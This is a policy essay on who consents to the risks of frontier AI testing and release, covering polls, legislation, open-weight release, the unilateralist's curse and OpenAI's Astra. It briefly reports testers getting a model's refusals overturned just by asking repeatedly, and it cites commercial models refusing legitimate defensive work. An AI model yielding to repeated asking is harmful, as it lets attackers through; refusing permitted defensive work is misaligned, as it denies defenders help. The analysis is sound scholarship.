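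Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes an earlier experiment with a more measurable effect, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft principles for an AI model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard ones. But the survey concludes that AI companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such methods, and it finds no strong incentive for them to share control of their models.

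Choosing participants more carefully would not solve this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes training models on the judgements of panels drawn by lot to match the population, but accepts that demographic balance is only part of democratic legitimacy. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control also depends on the stage at which people take part, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. The exercises at OpenAI and Stanford concerned how models and agents should behave. The decision to run a dangerous test comes at a different stage, and no panel of this kind could have stopped OpenAI from resuming its evaluations on 7 July 2026.

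### Making public support a condition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories chose themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what other people think. The prohibition would require developers to wait until the public had agreed, whereas they now proceed unless someone stops them.

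The statement does not specify how to measure this agreement, or in which countries. In the institute's announcement of the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Hardin (2026) writes that buy-in is sorely lacking and cites a new poll. If a poll can show this, a later poll could presumably show that the public had come to give its support.

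If scientists agreed that superhuman AI was safe, the 34 per cent in the 2025 survey who were waiting for confirmation would presumably drop their objection. Together with the 16 per cent who already favoured development, they would make up half the population. Bryson Gillette classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous, and if they all came to favour development, support would reach about two-thirds. The statement sets no threshold for what counts as "strong". The 30 per cent who want superhuman AI never to be developed would still have to live with it, so the condition amounts to majority approval and gives no individual a right to refuse.

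Some heads of AI companies have also called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. These measures might make bystanders safer, but would not require anyone to ask for their consent.

| Exercise | Who answered | What they judged | Information provided | Status of the answer |
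|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and how to develop advanced AI | Short descriptions, with benefits and risks to rate | Opinion |
| AP-NORC poll described by Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI and the government's priorities | No briefing reported | Opinion |
| CBS News and YouGov poll, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Whether to slow or stop AI, and who should manage it | No briefing reported | Opinion |
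| Model Spec survey by OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four replies was best | Selected prompts and replies | Advice, which OpenAI's reviewers could reject |
| Forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How companies should build and deploy AI agents | Vetted briefing, experts and discussion | Advice to companies |
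| Statement by the Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | More than 71,000 people who chose to sign | Whether to prohibit superintelligence for now | A paragraph of context | Opinion, in the form of a demand |

### What legislators have decided

Unlike all of these, laws bind developers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts companies' choices about how their models behave with democratic lawmaking, which is at least in principle transparent, accountable and open to the public.

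The European Union's AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted in 2024, comes closest to a public decision about risks to outsiders. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious effects on public health and safety, and to report serious incidents. These duties protect people who never use the models. But the Act sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain, so developers still have considerable freedom to decide that for everyone else.

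The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an evaluation it meant to keep isolated, even if the isolation later fails. The Act does require informed consent for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, with an exception for some law enforcement tests. But only the people who take part must consent, so bystanders are left out, much as they are under the US research rules.

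Legislators can also postpone protection. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The bodies that decided on the delay had the authority to do so. Europeans who dislike it can vote against the parties responsible, but people elsewhere who are exposed to the same systems can't.

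Brookings describes the US federal government's approach to AI as voluntary and focused on security and adoption. Most Republicans and most Democrats think the federal government does too little to regulate AI, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report by iDNES.cz on the ABC News poll. Some states have acted on their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

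The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. After negotiations with the governor, the final law dropped this direct protection for bystanders and kept requirements to publish and report. Citing this as a democratic decision not to forbid such releases would be a weak defence for a developer that caused harm. A legislature can reject a prohibition because the wording is vague or companies have lobbied well, without concluding that people should bear an unreasonable risk.

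The White House accord of September 2026 has less authority than either law. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who found a badly isolated test might well prevent the next break-in. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. Congress did not vote on it, and the companies' promises to a president are not permission from the people their tests might affect.

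Only the two laws are decisions by a legislature, and they mainly specify what developers must examine, publish and report. Neither legislature has decided how much danger outsiders must accept so that a test or release can go ahead.

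## Publishing and releasing dual-use AI capabilities

No legislature has limited how much danger a release may add for third parties, so developers mostly set that limit themselves when they decide who gets a new model and in what form. A model that is very good at finding software flaws puts a bank's customers in some danger from thieves however the developer releases it, but the form of release affects how many thieves can use the model and whether anyone can cut off their access.

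### Four forms of release

The developer could give the model only to vetted customers, such as security firms, or let anyone with an account use it on the company's servers. It could also keep the model private and publish a paper explaining how to build one, or it could publish the weights.

| Form of release | Whom the developer can exclude | What it can undo later | What a bystander can gain by objecting afterwards |
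|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Everyone it has not approved | It can end all access | The developer can narrow or end access |
| Public access through the company's servers | Users it catches, until they open another account | It can end all access | The developer can add safeguards or end access |
| Publication of a method | Nobody, though readers need skill and equipment | Nothing, once people have read it | At most, more caution next time |
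| Open-weight release | Nobody, though the largest models need costly computers | Nothing, once people have copies | At most, more caution next time |

None of these forms lets a bank customer opt out of the risk. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, she can at least complain to someone with the power to act.

That power has limits. Users can trick a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards, and spies may steal its weights. With open weights, the developer can't even see how people use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others, and that a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM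 models, so they are unlikely to be hostile to openness.

A developer that keeps a model closed for now can still publish its weights later. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set lower warning thresholds for an open-weight release than for a hosted model, where monitoring and bans can reduce the danger.

Publishing a method can endanger the people it is meant to protect. When programmers publish the fix for a flaw in a web browser, a skilled reader can use it to work out where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, summarises an October 2026 report in which the AI model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Hiding fixes forever would leave the flaws in place, so the sensible response is to deliver updates faster. But the browser's users are at risk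 until the update reaches them, and few of them know about this delay.

### What a release adds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an approach that judges an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning how much its release adds to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technologies. The reasoning is that a thief who already has a good model gains little from another one like it.

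OpenAI applied a version of this test to gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight than usual to what the release would add, because it could do so little once the models were out. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from three Chinese developers and with a version of its own o3 model not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. But other leading open-weight models did about as well, so on this test gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download.

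The estimate of what a release gives attackers depends on what the developer counts as already available. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had, to represent the most that an attacker could get from the public version by bypassing its safeguards. That is a reasonable upper limit, but if it overstates what attackers already have, the comparison understates what the release gives them.

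The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions also accumulate. Suppose ten developers in turn release models that each raise losses from fraud by 5 per cent over the previous level. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they raise losses by 63 per cent. If developers compared their models with what was available on a fixed date, the tenth would have to acknowledge the whole increase.

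#### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, it took the open model with the highest score on an index of many tests and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. This standard is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

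Even that may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. The leading companies also don't release some of their best models, and Epoch AI can't include a model in its index without enough public test results.

An average over many abilities is a poor measure of any one danger, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had found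 gaps of 6 to 10 months.

The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so progress through them may overstate what a model could do to a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, as a determined thief would. AISI also found that the models' safeguards were only a minor obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

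An October 2026 analysis listed by Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. It used a different index and a newer open model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

When closed models are improving quickly, an open-weight model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then did better in a joint British and American evaluation but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

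None of these comparisons measures harm, because a model can pass a test without making crime easier. Criminals also need money, patience and somewhere to hide. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

#### A trial with laboratory novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what AI adds. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind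 and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biological requests were off.

On the main measure, four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but saw far fewer successes than that. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model, they estimated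 that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

How much a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success matters depends on what success would lead to. Suppose 10,000 people wanted to cause an epidemic and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 would raise the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.4, which would matter a great deal even though hardly any of the 10,000 people would have benefited.

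The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced all of them. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A developer could cite the trial to argue that a model of that generation added only modestly to what a beginner could already do with a search engine, but not to defend a release in late 2026. The trial also tested beginners working alone, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or groups that divide the work.

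The study was a dual-use publication, and its procedure protected participants much more strictly than outsiders. A review board approved the protocol, and every participant gave written informed consent. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risk to everyone else from publishing the study, and authorised its release. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on that board. Specialists are well placed to notice a dangerous detail, but nobody on the board had been authorised to act for the people who would be harmed if it missed one.

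### "Others will release it anyway"

If open models are only a few months behind its own, a developer may argue that withholding its model is pointless. The developer is then assuming that a rival will release an equivalent model, that the release will come too soon for the delay to protect many people, and that nobody is to blame for an act that makes so little difference.

#### Whether the rival is certain to follow

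A developer can be fairly confident that somebody will publish a model with similar ordinary abilities within the year, but less confident about the most dangerous abilities. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its comparison can't predict whether open models will repeat them. A rival might also offer its model only as a hosted service, which would not replace an open-weight release.

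The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar question in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery, but at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated how likely Germany was to build one.

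The expectation that others will publish can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each publish only because they expect the other four to, all five will publish, and each will then cite the others as proof that it had no choice. They might all have held back if they could have trusted one another to do the same. In 1974, biologists agreed to a moratorium on joining DNA from different organisms, and they kept to it until they agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February. AI developers would find such an agreement harder to keep because they have more money at stake and more rivals abroad.

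#### Whether a few months matter

Suppose a new model lets criminals break into 50 hospitals a month, and hospitals need six months to repair the flaws it exploits. If the developer publishes the weights today and the hospitals start repairs today, criminals break into 300 hospitals. If the developer instead warns the hospitals today and a rival publishes an equivalent model in four months, only two months of repairs remain, and criminals break into 100.

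AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. The time helps only if someone uses it. If no hospital begins repairs until the first attack, a four-month delay only postpones the 300 break-ins. A developer that wants credit for waiting should therefore tell the likely victims what is coming and help them prepare. Many hospitals can't repair their systems on request because they depend on equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates.

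#### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle can't defend himself by saying that another thief was about to take it. The owner would have lost the bicycle anyway, but this thief took it, so he must give it back. If only consequences matter, his theft did almost no harm. But if people have rights against one another, the owner can still complain that he violated her rights.

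Cases are harder when declining the work makes matters worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A person who counts only consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer left out George's own commitments, but he did not dismiss it as stupid.

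A developer can seldom use George's excuse. George would keep the enthusiast out of the laboratory by taking the job, since only one of them can have it. An open-weight release doesn't stop a more reckless company from publishing its own model the next day, and criminals can then choose whichever suits them better. A careful developer might draw honest users away from a rival's less safe model, which would be a real benefit, but criminals could still use that model.

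The availability of an equivalent model can still affect what a developer ought to do. If one is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish another protects almost nobody and may deprive researchers of something useful. The argument for publishing is much weaker if the equivalent model is only predicted. In both cases, the fact that people would have been endangered anyway does not mean they agreed to the risk.

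### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers could each release the same dangerous capability, the least worried developer decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every developer cares only about the common good, an effect they call the unilateralist’s curse.

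Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it rises to about 65 per cent.

These figures apply only if the developers make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent. Real developers share some methods but not others, so the true chance is probably between 10 per cent and the figure for independent mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues also assume good intentions, but a company that expects to earn billions from a release has an additional reason to judge it safe.

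The unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can undo the act. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and devastated large areas of farmland.

#### What a cautious developer should do

Sharing evidence would help, since developers who disagree may know different things. But they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous information.

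A developer that can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. It should ask what it would believe if it knew that every other developer had examined the same capability and decided against release, because only then would its decision make the difference. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone developer should release whenever it expects any net benefit, but if there are four developers, each should release only if the benefit it expects exceeds the typical error in such estimates.

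A majority vote works better where the developers can organise one. In the five-developer example, at least three would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, blocking releases that would do more good than harm. If each developer had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such a release dangerous, at least one of them would block it 41 per cent of the time. This is another reason to doubt an individual veto, besides the obstinacy of the people who might use it.

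#### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues note that leaving the decision to national law is not enough, because the most optimistic country could then decide for everyone, just as the most optimistic developer could before. A vote limited to organisations able to make the release may include too many enthusiasts, since others may lack the means only because they judged the release a bad idea and never built them. A developer that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a poor claim to vote on what the others do.

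Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting everyone affected vote. They imagine a case in which two of the three agents who could act are in favour, but nearly all of the millions of people affected are against. They leave the question open because they are mainly concerned with avoiding errors.

A three-to-two vote among AI companies would make a mistaken release less likely, but the companies would still be deciding how much danger other people should bear. The decision should therefore rest with a body that sees all the developers' evidence, can act without unanimity and answers to the people at risk. A statutory regulator could fill this role for a risk within one country. No such body exists for the whole world, so a developer planning a worldwide release should at least treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that the release may be a mistake.

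#### The objection from history

Many acts that people now admire began with someone who refused to go along with everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that their advice would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them.

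They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thought that some rashness did them good. Neither reply proves that the curse has done more harm than good overall. But there is more reason for caution in releasing a dangerous model than there was in Ellsberg's case, because he gave citizens information they needed to judge their own government, whereas a developer that publishes a hacking tool mostly gives power over bystanders to whoever wants it.

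### Who pays for withholding

Researchers, small companies and poorer countries can object that a developer decided to keep a model closed without asking them. Tse and colleagues list what they would lose. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. A clinic that is not allowed to send patients' records abroad, or has no reliable internet connection, can run an open model on its own computers. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt an open model for themselves. Open weights also spread the ability to build and check AI beyond a few rich firms and countries.

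Defenders against crime have one of the strongest cases, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

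Both are probably right about some defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who could start using a new model within hours. A rural hospital with one overworked technician may face a better-equipped attacker and gain nothing from the same weights unless a security firm or a charity uses them on its behalf.

Withholding a model from people doesn't wrong them in quite the way that endangering them would, because their claim to a useful tool is weaker than their claim not to be put in danger. But a developer owes a clinic more help if criminals have already learned to misuse the developer's hosted model.

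Closed developers can meet part of the need without publishing weights. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for its models to defenders with few resources. The first recipients were security companies whose work may protect many others. But if OpenAI divided that sum among 10,000 hospitals, each would get $1,000. A developer can also later change or withdraw a model it hosts, which it cannot do to a copy on a clinic's own machine.

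How much people lose when a developer withholds a capability also depends on the capability. A speaker of a neglected language needs a model that translates well, and she loses little if its developer removes its ability to break into computers before publishing it. The choice is hard when the same skill both protects and endangers people, as in software security. The developer should then consider the interests of people who would lose from secrecy, and should not assume that customers who can pay for access represent them.

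### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before and said it was sharing it to be transparent. The public learned of the possible danger quickly but was not consulted about it.

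On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. During testing, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

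OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available on its own servers, with safeguards against misuse. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced security work. The company would then widen that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

#### Who decided

OpenAI took the decision under its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote itself. It defined the threshold, carried out or commissioned the tests, and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company had delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards, but it also had a commercial reason to resume. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of AI for defence against hackers as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

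#### Whom it consulted

Experts helped assess the model, and people inside and outside OpenAI tried to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI was also working with other companies on a common scale for rating ways to evade safeguards. These groups could tell OpenAI how likely the safeguards were to fail, but *Path to Astra* mentions no consultation with hospitals, software users or the public about how much danger was acceptable.

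#### Who bears what remains

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the company's previous model. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve. Separate filters and account monitoring may catch many of those, so the figure doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. If they miss one, the loss will fall mainly on the owners of the attacked computers and the people whose data is stored there. Most of these people have never heard of the threshold for release, and they had no part in choosing it.

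The restrictions also disadvantage defenders. OpenAI admits that its checks may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and expects more friction at first than it ultimately intends. Security teams outside the small group of testers must protect their systems without Astra's full abilities, and they had no say in who joined the group.

Even so, OpenAI's restricted release was much better for bystanders than publishing the weights would have been. If someone finds a way round the filters, OpenAI can still tighten them, close accounts or shut the model down. The restriction may also give defenders time. If open models still trail by six to seven months in hacking ability, one could match Astra in the spring of 2027, though the gap may change.

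OpenAI could have gone further without giving dangerous details to attackers. It could have published the criteria for choosing testers, reserved places for hospitals and for organisations in poorer countries, and asked a public authority to approve the remaining risk. In the United States, such an authority would have needed new powers. The White House has a scheme for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. The scheme is also voluntary, so companies can ignore a review and still decide for themselves whether to accept the remaining risk.
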